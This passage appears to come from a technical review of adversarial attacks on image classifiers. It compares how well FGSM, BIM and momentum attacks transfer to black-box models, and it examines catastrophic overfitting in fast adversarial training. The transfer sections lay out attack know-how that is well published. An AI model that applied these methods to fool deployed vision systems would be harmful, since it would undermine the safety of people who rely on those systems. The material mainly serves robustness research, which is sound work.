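The same study's settings for BIM and PGD are harder to compare. BIM has a budget of 8 and takes ten steps of 2, enough to cross the whole allowed range. PGD has a budget of about 25 but takes only five steps of 2, so no pixel can move more than 10 from its random starting point, and one that starts near the wrong edge of the range stays on the wrong side of its original value. This schedule could explain a weaker result for PGD than for BIM, and the roughly tripled budget could explain a stronger one.

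## Which attack works better against a model the attacker cannot inspect?

An attacker who cannot compute a model's gradients can make adversarial images using a different model, the source, and try them on the target. In early tests of these transfer attacks, FGSM did best, followed by BIM and then Iter-LL, the reverse of their white-box order. Adding a random step made a single-step attack transfer worse. From late 2017, however, researchers modified BIM in ways that made it transfer far better than FGSM.

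### Counting transfers

Kurakin and colleagues attacked 1,000 random ImageNet images on each of four Inception models, with a perturbation budget of 16, and tested the resulting images on the other three. The table adds BIM and top-5 errors to the earlier comparison between two separately trained Inception v3 networks.

| Attack | Transfer rate | Second model's top-1 error, all images | Second model's top-5 error, all images |
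|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 52% | 28% |
| BIM | 46% | 51% | 17% |
| Iter-LL | 13% | 32% | 12% |

The transfer rate is the relevant measure if the attacker tests every image on the source model and discards the failures, but the error rates are more relevant if the attacker has to use every image.

BIM's transfer rate is 10 points lower than FGSM's, but the top-1 error it causes is almost the same because it fools the source model more often, which leaves more adversarial images that could transfer. A rough calculation shows this effect, assuming that each model misclassifies about 220 of the 1,000 clean images, in line with Inception v3's error rate on the full validation set, and that the attacks correct none of those mistakes.

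| Attack | Images that newly fool the first model | Of these, images that fool the second | Second model's other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 430 | 240 | 280 |
| BIM | 560 | 260 | 250 |
| Iter-LL | 780 | 100 | 220 |

By this estimate, the number of successful adversarial examples that transfer is slightly higher for BIM than for FGSM, but BIM starts with more of them. The two attacks differ more clearly in their effect on Inception v3's top-5 error, which is about 6% on clean images. FGSM raises it by roughly 22 percentage points and BIM by only 11.

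Results for this pair of models also overstate how well BIM transfers in general. Across all 12 combinations of source and target, transfer rates ranged from 47% to 59% for FGSM, from 30% to 46% for BIM and from 9% to 15% for Iter-LL. FGSM caused a higher top-1 error than BIM in every combination, by 1 to 10 points. All three attacks transferred better with a larger budget. Raising the budget from 8 to 16 increased the number of images that fooled the source by less than 1%, but increased the number that also fooled the target by more than 20%.

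Targeting the least likely class seems to weaken transfer mainly when the attack takes many steps. From Inception v4 to Inception v3, Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of 47% for FGSM, 43% for BIM and 30% for Iter-LL. Tramèr and colleagues measured 43.8% for Step-LL between the same two architectures. Targeting the least likely class therefore lowered the error rate by about 3 points for the single-step attack and 13 points for the iterative attack, although the comparison mixes models from two papers.

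### The random step makes transfer worse

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how well R+Step-LL transfers, using 10,000 images and a budget of 16. They did not publish the same test for R+FGSM.

| Source | Target | Step-LL | R+Step-LL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | Inception v3 | 43.8% | 42.6% |
| Inception v4 | Inception v3 trained on Step-LL | 36.3% | 31.4% |
| Inception v3 trained on Step-LL | Inception v4 | 31.1% | 23.2% |
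| Inception v3 trained on Step-LL | Inception v3 | 36.4% | 26.7% |

The random step lowered the error rate in all 20 combinations of source and target model tested. The rate fell by 1 to 4 percentage points between undefended models, by about 4 to 5 points from an undefended source to a defended target, and by 6 to 10 points from a defended source to an undefended target.

One possible cause is that the perturbation is only about 0.71 times as long as Step-LL's. Transfer improves with the perturbation budget, so a shorter perturbation should transfer somewhat less well.

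Size alone does not easily explain why the amount by which the random step weakens the attack depends so much on the source model. Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of clean images. Step-LL images made on Inception v4 raised that error rate by 21.8 points, and R+Step-LL images raised it by 20.6. When the images were made on the defended Inception v3, the increases were 14.4 and 4.7 points. The random step therefore removed about 6% of the added error with Inception v4 as the source and 67% with the defended Inception v3.

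On the defended source, the same random step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. The gradient a short distance from the image was evidently useful for attacking that model but much less useful for attacking others. This fits the idea that some perturbations exploit details of the source model. But masking may also have changed how many pixels returned to their original values, which Tramèr and colleagues do not report. Applying Step-LL to a random half of the pixels would allow a comparison between perturbations of equal length.

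A broader test applied five attacks to three source models and to the three combined, giving 20 transfer attacks. FGSM had the highest transfer rates. The most successful transfer attack caused a 40.8% error rate on the Inception v3 model trained on Step-LL, compared with 26.6% for white-box Step-LL. Ensemble Adversarial Training cut the worst-case error rate to about 34%.

### What a photograph undoes

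In the printed-photo experiment, the attacker had the right model but could not control exactly which pixel values reached it. Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect with the destruction rate:

$$d = \frac{\text{images correct when clean, wrong under attack, and correct again after the change}}{\text{images correct when clean and wrong under attack}}.$$

A second test used a prefiltered set of 102 images for each attack and budget, in addition to the randomly chosen images described earlier. An image qualified only if the model classified the clean version correctly and gave the attacked version a wrong label with a probability of at least 0.8, with the true class outside its top five. The table shows the share of these attacks that photography undid.

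| Budget | FGSM | BIM | Iter-LL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.5% | 80.8% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 32.4% | 77.5% | 91.9% |
| 8 | 14.6% | 64.7% | 88.9% |
| 16 | 5.1% | 60.0% | 87.5% |

Prefiltering the images to keep only confident successes helped FGSM, as expected, but hurt BIM and Iter-LL. At a budget of 16, it lowered FGSM's destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that stopped fooling the model once photographed, from 12.5% on random images to 5.1%. The rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for BIM and from 72.2% to 87.5% for Iter-LL. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through fine adjustments to exact pixel values, which a photograph does not preserve.

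However, the prefiltered groups are not equally difficult. At a budget of 16, the true class was outside the top five for 41% of the random images under FGSM, 69% under BIM and 99% under Iter-LL. The filter is therefore stricter for FGSM and probably selects more fragile images. In support of this, the model misclassified 18.2% of the photographs of clean originals in FGSM's group at the same budget, against 6.7% in BIM's and 4.2% in Iter-LL's. The selection may account for part of the gap between 5.1% and 60.0%, but hardly all of it.

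Kurakin and colleagues then applied simpler changes digitally, one at a time. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of FGSM and BIM attacks and fewer than 20% of Iter-LL attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, in some cases as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks. Iterative perturbations are therefore fragile even when the model stays the same, so differences between models' weights need not be the only cause of poor transfer.

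### Do iterative attacks fit the source too closely?

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that overfitting to the source model's parameters might explain poor transfer, but did not test this. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), Dong, Liao and colleagues ran BIM on Inception v3 with one to ten steps. Success against three other models fell gradually as the number of steps increased, which they regard as proof of overfitting. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 ImageNet models, also found that attacks with fewer steps usually transferred better.

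The experiment by Dong and colleagues changed both the number of steps and the size of the perturbation. They set the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, so pixels whose updates changed direction ended up short of the budget's limit, and more steps also meant smaller perturbations. The drop in transfer that Tao, Dai and colleagues blamed on constant step sizes has the same problem.

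Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, separated the effects of step count and step size by holding the step size fixed while adding steps. They attacked ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16 and tested the images on several other networks. In this setup, more steps improved transfer, and with enough steps BIM transferred better than FGSM. Larger steps also improved transfer when the number of steps was fixed.

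Transfer success rose with the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which suggests that BIM's short perturbations partly explain its weaker transfer. Zhang and colleagues point out that length cannot be the whole explanation. FGSM already moves every pixel by the full budget, except pixels with no gradient or at the limits of the pixel range, so greater length alone could not have put BIM ahead.

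These results rule out the simple overfitting explanation, in which every extra step makes transfer worse. They don't settle whether BIM depends too much on one particular source model, but there is good evidence that it does. Dong and colleagues combined three source models by averaging their raw class scores, then tested the resulting adversarial images on a fourth model. They used only images that all the models classified correctly when clean.

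| Target | FGSM, three sources | BIM, three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% |

BIM beat FGSM on all four targets. The best single source had given BIM 37.8% and FGSM 35.0% against Inception v3, so extra sources helped BIM far more. This would make sense if BIM's extra steps exploit weaknesses of the source models. Many weaknesses of a single source are specific to that model, but using three sources forces the attack to find perturbations that work on all of them.

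Gubri, Cordy and colleagues got a similar benefit from variations of one model in *LGV* (2022). Adding random noise to the weights of a ResNet-50 source raised BIM's success against ResNet-152 from 29.6% to 40.5%, but adding noise to the input gradients did not help. They then trained the source for a few more epochs at a high learning rate, saved its weights at intervals and used a different saved version at each step of the attack. Success rose to 85.5%, although the attack still computed only one gradient per step.

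### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' own remedy was MI-FGSM, which keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of that total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t^{adv}, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t^{adv}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The total $g$ starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives every step the same overall weight. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total remains at each step. With μ = 0, the method is BIM, and with μ = 1, it adds up all the scaled gradients so far. Transfer was best with μ at about 1.

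The table gives success rates for images made on Inception v3 with a budget of 16 and, for the iterative attacks, ten steps.

| Target | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 itself (white-box) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, Ensemble Adversarial Training | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

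Across all 12 combinations of undefended models, MI-FGSM succeeded 1.8 to 3 times as often as BIM. BIM was not always the worst of the three, since it beat FGSM on Inception v3 when the source was Inception v4 (35.8% against 32.7%) or Inception ResNet v2 (37.8% against 32.6%).

Momentum does not necessarily raise the source model's own loss more. On the two-pixel loss used earlier, four steps of 0.25 take BIM to (1, 0), where the loss is 2, and MI-FGSM to (1, 0.25), where it is 1.5. MI-FGSM reaches a lower loss because it follows a change of direction only after the change persists. At the third step, the current gradient points towards lowering the second pixel, but it only cancels the gradient accumulated over the first two steps, so the pixel does not move at that step.

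Dong and colleagues think MI-FGSM transfers well because this steadiness carries the attack past small regions where only the source model makes a mistake. Tao and colleagues repeated this explanation in 2025. Successive updates pointed in more similar directions under MI-FGSM than under BIM. But steadier directions also make perturbations longer. Dong and colleagues mention this as another possible reason, and their experiments do not separate the two.

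Combining sources and momentum made the attack stronger. With three undefended sources, MI-FGSM fooled the fourth model on 70% to 88% of images. Models defended by Ensemble Adversarial Training were harder to fool. With six sources, some of them defended in the same way, MI-FGSM fooled them on 23% to 40% of images, compared with 10% to 19% for BIM and 6% to 15% for FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues had found no benefit from combining three sources against their defended models, but they did not use momentum and all their sources were undefended.

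### Changing the image before each gradient

Another remedy is to resize and pad the image at random before computing each gradient. The perturbation then has to work on many slightly different versions of the image, which makes it less dependent on exact pixel positions. In Gubri and colleagues' tests transferring attacks from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, this raised BIM's success rate from 29.6% to 56.4%. Momentum alone raised it to 36.3%, and the two together raised it to 63.8%.

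These transformations also change the effect of extra steps. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), which introduced the method, found that success on unseen models kept rising with the number of steps. When the attack also used momentum, extra steps stopped helping against adversarially trained targets.

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) tested an iterative attack with momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients. Going from 10 steps to 50 raised its success on undefended models by an average of 6.9%. On defended models, success first rose and then fell as the number of steps grew. The paper attributes the decline to overfitting.

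### Transfer benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred transfer attacks under shared settings. For most of the untargeted attacks, they made adversarial versions of 1,000 images on ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6. They then tested these images on three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences.

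The published averages include results on ResNet-50, the source model, so they favour attacks that do well on it. BIM averages 27.7% and FGSM 30.3%, a gap of less than 3 points. The last column below leaves ResNet-50 out, and the gap grows to 7 points.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Swin transformer | Mean of the 12 other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
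| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 33.1% |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 45.3% | 45.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 88.3% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 96.3% | 90.4% |

MEF searches for perturbations in flat regions of the loss, where small changes barely affect the loss. OPS combines many image transformations with random perturbations. Both attacks are iterative and fooled other models far more often than FGSM did. The gains were smaller against the adversarially trained model in the test, whose error rate was 39.7% under BIM, 47.6% under MEF and 60.9% under OPS.

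BIM did worse than FGSM on all 12 models, so the early finding still holds on newer architectures. But Wang and colleagues used the schedule that Zhang and colleagues had criticised, in which the step size equals the budget divided by the number of steps. Their benchmark therefore does not show how BIM would do with larger steps or more steps. It also fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients, and several of the strongest attacks compute many gradients at each step.

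Real attackers may do worse than these figures suggest. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that they trained their source models on the same data as the targets, which gives the attacker more information than their own definition of a transfer attack allows. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues more generally that a popular way of testing transfer relies on an assumption that violates the black-box setting.

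No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of a random start on transfer. Wang and colleagues' comparison of gradient-based attacks includes neither R+FGSM nor PGD. The 2023 benchmark *BlackboxBench* describes PGD's random start and separately notes that BIM transfers worse than FGSM.

Wang and colleagues find that attacks benefit from using gradients at several points near the current image. One such method, variance tuning, corrects the current gradient using gradients from randomly sampled nearby points. Adding it to MI-FGSM raised the mean success rate on the 12 other models from 33.1% to 48.8%. The random samples affect only the direction of the step, whereas R+FGSM's single random sample stays in the image and uses up half the perturbation budget.

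## Does training on randomised single-step attacks make a model robust?

Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM, which finds many of the perturbations that gradient masking hides from FGSM. After 100 epochs (passes through the training data), the network classified more than 90% of R+FGSM images correctly, but only 18.0% of images perturbed with 20 steps of PGD.

Training on PGD images works much better. Mądry and colleagues used it to train an MNIST network that stayed more than 89% accurate under the strongest attack they tried, and a CIFAR-10 network that stayed 46% accurate. To see how close PGD comes to the worst perturbation, they ran it on the same image from 100,000 random starts. The runs ended at many different points, but the losses there were all similar. If other gradient-based attacks can't find a much higher loss than PGD does, a model with low loss on PGD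 images should resist those attacks too.

The drawback of PGD training is that it takes more computation. With seven PGD steps, each batch of images needs seven gradients for the attack and one to update the model's weights, compared with two for a single-step attack. Ensemble Adversarial Training, which takes some of its attack images from other models, needs less computation but gives little protection against white-box iterative attacks. Researchers have therefore kept looking for a way to train robust models with single-step attacks.

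### A random start that worked

Wong and colleagues used FGSM-RS, their single-step attack with a uniform random start, to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. They tested the model with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM-RS, step of 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
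| FGSM-RS, step of 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM-RS, step of 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

FGSM-RS gives most of the robustness of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time. Wong and colleagues describe it as being as effective as PGD training, which is true compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for a different architecture and under a weaker test. But PGD training on Wong and colleagues' own faster schedule reached 50.7%, 4.6 points better than their best FGSM-RS model.

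Starting the attack away from the original image seems to matter more than choosing the starting point at random. When Wong and colleagues started each training attack from the perturbation left over from the previous batch of images, the model was still 42.4% accurate under PGD.

A good score under PGD can come from gradient masking, so small MNIST networks were also checked with mixed-integer programming, which uses no attack and can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes a network's prediction. At a budget of 25.5, it confirmed 96.8% accuracy for the network trained with FGSM-RS and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD. The calculation was too large to finish at 76.5, the budget used in training.

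Wong and colleagues also compared their method directly with R+FGSM on MNIST. They combined each method's random start with each method's step size and trained ten networks for every combination, with a perturbation budget of 76.5.

| Random start | Gradient step | Mean accuracy under PGD | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the budget, up or down (R+FGSM) | Half the budget (R+FGSM) | 34.6% | 36.1 |
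| Half the budget, up or down | Whole budget | 26.5% | 32.5 |
| Uniform within the budget | Half the budget | 72.9% | 10.4 |
| Uniform within the budget (FGSM-RS) | Whole budget (FGSM-RS) | 86.2% | 0.75 |

Most of the improvement comes from the uniform start. The longer step helps only in combination with it.

R+FGSM's standard deviation is larger than its mean, so the ten networks must have differed widely. Five networks at 0% and five at 69% would give almost the same mean and standard deviation. Tramèr and colleagues' 18.0% came from a single network, and another training run might have scored much higher or lower. R+FGSM training can therefore produce a fairly robust model, but it does not do so reliably.

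### How a model collapses

The zeros in the CIFAR-10 table come from catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the attack it trains on. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one FGSM-trained ResNet-18 as this happened on CIFAR-10, again with a budget of 8.

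For the first 22 epochs, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the single step was nearly as strong an attack as PGD. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The model had switched from being robust to masking its gradients, both of which keep the loss on FGSM images low.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tracked how much the gradient changes near an image, using a measure they call gradient alignment:

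$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(x,y),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\right)\right].$$

Here $\eta$ is a uniformly random perturbation within the budget, and the average is over images and random draws. A value of 1 means the gradient points the same way everywhere near the image. For the two-pixel loss used earlier, the gradient is (2, 1) at the original image and (0.5, −0.5) at (0.5, 0.5), so the cosine between the two gradients is 0.32. In the ResNet-18, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

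Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated FGSM training and saved the model much more often. The main drop in accuracy under PGD took only about 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, it fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Anyone who monitored only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM would have thought training was going unusually well.

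Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a shallow network, which had a single layer of four convolutional filters and was trained with a budget of 10. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplifies small noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the others. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

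A random start raises the perturbation budget at which FGSM training fails, but it does not prevent the failure. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6 and FGSM-RS up to 9, but at 10 FGSM-RS also ended with 0% accuracy under PGD. Training on two-step PGD collapsed too, though at larger budgets than FGSM did, so an extra gradient step does not guarantee robustness either.

One remedy is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues ran a short PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy dropped suddenly. This made plain FGSM training work at a budget of 8, with 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but training ended too soon and clean accuracy was 71.1% instead of 85.2%. At a budget of 16, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.2% accuracy under attack from FGSM-RS with early stopping and 30.7% from ten-step PGD training.

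Results on ImageNet differ from those on CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues reported that FGSM-RS models were 43.4% accurate under PGD at a budget of 2 and 30.2% at 4. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training does not collapse at those budgets either, so the accuracies are not evidence that the random start was needed. In their runs at a budget of 6, FGSM-RS collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not, the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this difference may have been due to chance.

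### Why does a random start help?

Wong and colleagues attribute robustness to variety in the training perturbations. A model trained on FGSM or R+FGSM images, in which each pixel changes by the full budget or not at all, could learn to resist only those changes and remain vulnerable to intermediate ones. In support of this, they found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed model tended to fall between zero and the full budget, whereas most of those against a robust model were close to the full budget.

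Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by removing the variety from PGD training. After ten steps of PGD, they moved every pixel to one edge of its budget or the other, so the training examples contained no changes in between. Over five runs with a budget of 8, the resulting models were 50.6% accurate under PGD, compared with 50.5% after ordinary PGD training.

This rules out the strong version of Wong and colleagues' claim, that the training images must span the whole allowed region. A weaker version, that single-step attacks need varied images, could still be true. Variety may keep the model from adapting to a single-step attack's weaknesses, whereas ten-step PGD may not need it because it is good at finding a harmful corner.

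Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation smaller. Take a pixel that starts uniformly between −ε and ε and then moves up by α. It reaches the edge with probability α/2ε, and otherwise it stops somewhere short of it. Averaging the squared change over all starting points gives a typical Euclidean length of

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2} \;=\; \sqrt{d}\;\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}},$$

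where $d$ is the number of pixel values. FGSM's perturbation has length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. With the recommended step of 1.25ε, FGSM-RS's is 0.89 times as long. The error of a straight-line approximation grows roughly with the square of the length, so it should be about a fifth smaller. With a step of 2ε, the two lengths are equal, which fits the failure of FGSM-RS with a step of 16.

If perturbation length is what matters, FGSM with a slightly shorter step should work as well without randomness. At a budget of 8, FGSM-RS's perturbations are about as long as those of FGSM with a step of 7. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained models both ways and got 45.4% accuracy under PGD with the shorter FGSM step and 45.6% with FGSM-RS. FGSM with the full step of 8 gave 36.4%.

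However, all three of those figures come from training with early stopping, so they show only that the two attacks train equally good models if training stops in time. The attacks may still differ in how well they prevent the collapse. FGSM training with a step of 7 is the same as FGSM training at a budget of 7, above the limit of 6 that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found for plain FGSM.

The limits for the two methods also suggest that perturbation length only partly explains the difference between them. By the paper's formula, FGSM-RS perturbations at a budget of 9 are as long as FGSM perturbations at a budget of 8, yet FGSM-RS still worked at 9 while FGSM collapsed at 8.

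The MNIST experiment also suggests that shorter perturbations are not enough to prevent a collapse. R+FGSM's perturbations are shorter than those of FGSM-RS with a full step (0.71 against 0.82 times the length of FGSM's), but R+FGSM was far less reliable to train on. These lengths ignore the limits of the pixel range, which matter on MNIST because most pixels are fully black or white. However, those limits shorten both perturbations and seem unlikely to reverse the order.

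### GradAlign and N-FGSM

Whatever the role of length, the collapse comes with a sharp rise in curvature, so a more direct remedy is to train the model to keep its gradients aligned. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\left(1-\cos\left(\nabla_x L(x,y),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\right)\right).$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero when the two gradients point the same way. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse at any budget up to 16, or at 24 or 32. But reducing the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training and so removes much of the reason for using a single-step attack.

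Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, looked for the part of GradAlign that makes it effective. They first replaced the penalty on gradients with a penalty on differences between the model's outputs, which took about half the time and performed slightly better. Then they dropped the penalty and kept only the noise. Their method, NoiseAug, adds random noise to the image, treats the noisy image as the original, and takes an ordinary FGSM step from there.

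At a budget of 16, NoiseAug models were 29.4% accurate under PGD. Models trained without the noise were 0% accurate, even with three standard kinds of data augmentation that cut out or blend parts of images. The benefit therefore came from the noise and not simply from more varied training images. Niu and colleagues attribute it to a loss that is closer to linear around each image.

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues published in the same year, is very similar. It draws its noise from a wider range than the budget allows and does not clip the result back to the budget. The model therefore trains on images that are further from the originals than those produced by any attack it has to resist.

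This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a random start helps by making perturbations smaller. Suppose the noise is uniform between −kε and kε and the gradient step has size ε. If the noise and the gradient signs are independent, the perturbation's typical length is $\sqrt{1+k^2/3}$ times that of FGSM, which is 1.15 times for k = 1 and 1.53 times for k = 2. The gradient step alone is as long as FGSM's, so counting only that step doesn't support the idea either.

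N-FGSM fits better with the idea that variety helps, since wider noise and no clipping give a greater range of perturbations. But it doesn't test that idea, because the noise also changes the shape of the loss. In the dented version of the two-pixel loss, one small dent around the original image was enough to defeat FGSM. If training computes the gradient at a different noisy point every time, a model would need misleading gradients across much of the region to weaken the attack in the same way, and wider noise would make that harder.

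The evidence therefore supports Andriushchenko and Flammarion's link between curvature and collapse more strongly than their explanation of the random start. A shorter perturbation can reduce the effect of curvature on the attack, and noise that keeps the loss from curving seems to do the same.

### Which fast methods hold up?

Papers on fast adversarial training have used different architectures, schedules and amounts of data. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each three times for 100 epochs under the same settings. The table shows the accuracy of some of these methods under AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are harder sets of small images, with 100 and 200 classes.

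| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM-RS | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 minutes |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 minutes |

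N-FGSM takes about as long as FGSM-RS and beats it on all three datasets. It is also much more consistent, with a standard deviation between runs on CIFAR-10 of 0.4 points, compared with 5.3 for FGSM-RS. GradAlign is at most half a point better than N-FGSM on the two CIFAR datasets and worse on Tiny ImageNet, where it took longer than PGD training.

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or beat PGD training, but this depends on which PGD result they use for comparison. The single-step methods all average the model's weights during training, which generally improves robustness, so the fair comparison is with the PGD result in the last row of the table. LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training, comes within half a point of that result on CIFAR-10 and within 0.3 points on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet it is ahead by 0.1 points, less than the variation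 between runs. LIET therefore comes close to matching PGD training in well under half the training time. Pan is also one of LIET's authors, so an independent test would be useful.

The benchmark's 37.3% for plain FGSM measures the robustness of the best saved model, and is misleadingly high if read as the result of a full training run. Pan and Yao kept the version of each model that did best under a ten-step PGD attack on held-out images, so a later collapse would not affect its score. When Pan retrained plain FGSM under the same protocol, all three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. The benchmark does not include training on R+FGSM.

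N-FGSM's success also depends on the dataset. *SORA* tested it on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, using the best settings from earlier work. N-FGSM reached 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the paper's own method reached 35.5%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where N-FGSM reached 15.5% and the paper's method 18.6%. Tuning the older methods did not solve the problem, because the settings tested either failed on PathMNIST or did much worse on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

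GradAlign also failed in a later test. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained with it three times on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16, and training collapsed every time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported no collapse at that budget. The two papers used different setups, so the difference could come from the penalty strength or the training schedule. Either way, GradAlign does not prevent the collapse under all reasonable settings.

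### Explanations from 2026

To find the cause, Pan compared the model's current weights with their running average, which was still robust during the collapse, and tested models at points on the straight line between them. Once the collapse had begun, moving from the average to the current weights removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole line. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the model back to the robust weights.

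This suggests a repair that takes little compute. Pan replaces the current weights with the average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. He applied this to a single-step method that also penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, compared with none of four with them. The runs with resets had a mean accuracy of 50.5% under AutoAttack, the same as PGD training with averaged weights.

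Only one of those four runs triggered a reset, so the main result includes just one rescue. A controlled test on that run is more convincing. With a threshold of 8 points, the model finished at 50.6%. Raising the threshold to 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, and the model finished at 7.9%. Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. By the same calculation, three stable runs, a common number in this field, are compatible with a rate of up to 63%.

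Weight drift is an incomplete explanation. If a model can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by masking its gradients, one would expect that loss to be nearly flat. Pan argues that random noise in training makes the weights wander along this flat direction. But the resets fail for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too, and Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift. Something other than noise must therefore push the weights in plain FGSM training, the case where the collapse is best known.

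Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a particular answer whenever the pattern appears in an image. In their account, the FGSM perturbation comes to contain a faint pattern that identifies the correct class, and the model learns to use it. This resembles label leaking and would explain why accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy after a collapse.

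To test the idea, they added a penalty that discourages perturbations for the same class from resembling one another. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16, FGSM-RS had a final accuracy under AutoAttack of 0% without the penalty and 14.8% with it. This is reasonable evidence that shared patterns play some part in the collapse, but not that they start it, because quite different changes, such as adding noise, also prevent it.

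Another of their measurements fits the theory poorly. Perturbations for images of the same class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, even though PGD training does not normally collapse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that PGD finds more meaningful directions, which resemble one another within a class. If they are right, similarity alone cannot identify a harmful pattern.

They also found that collapsed models have some weights far from the average for their layer. Penalising those outliers kept all three of their FGSM-RS runs stable at a budget of 16. This is consistent with the single-layer result, where one filter grew much larger than the rest, and may be the closest anyone has come to finding an equivalent in a deep network.

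*SORA* goes back to curvature and adjusts the length of the gradient step to it. Let $g$ be the gradient at the random starting point and $g'$ the gradient at the attacked image. The method computes

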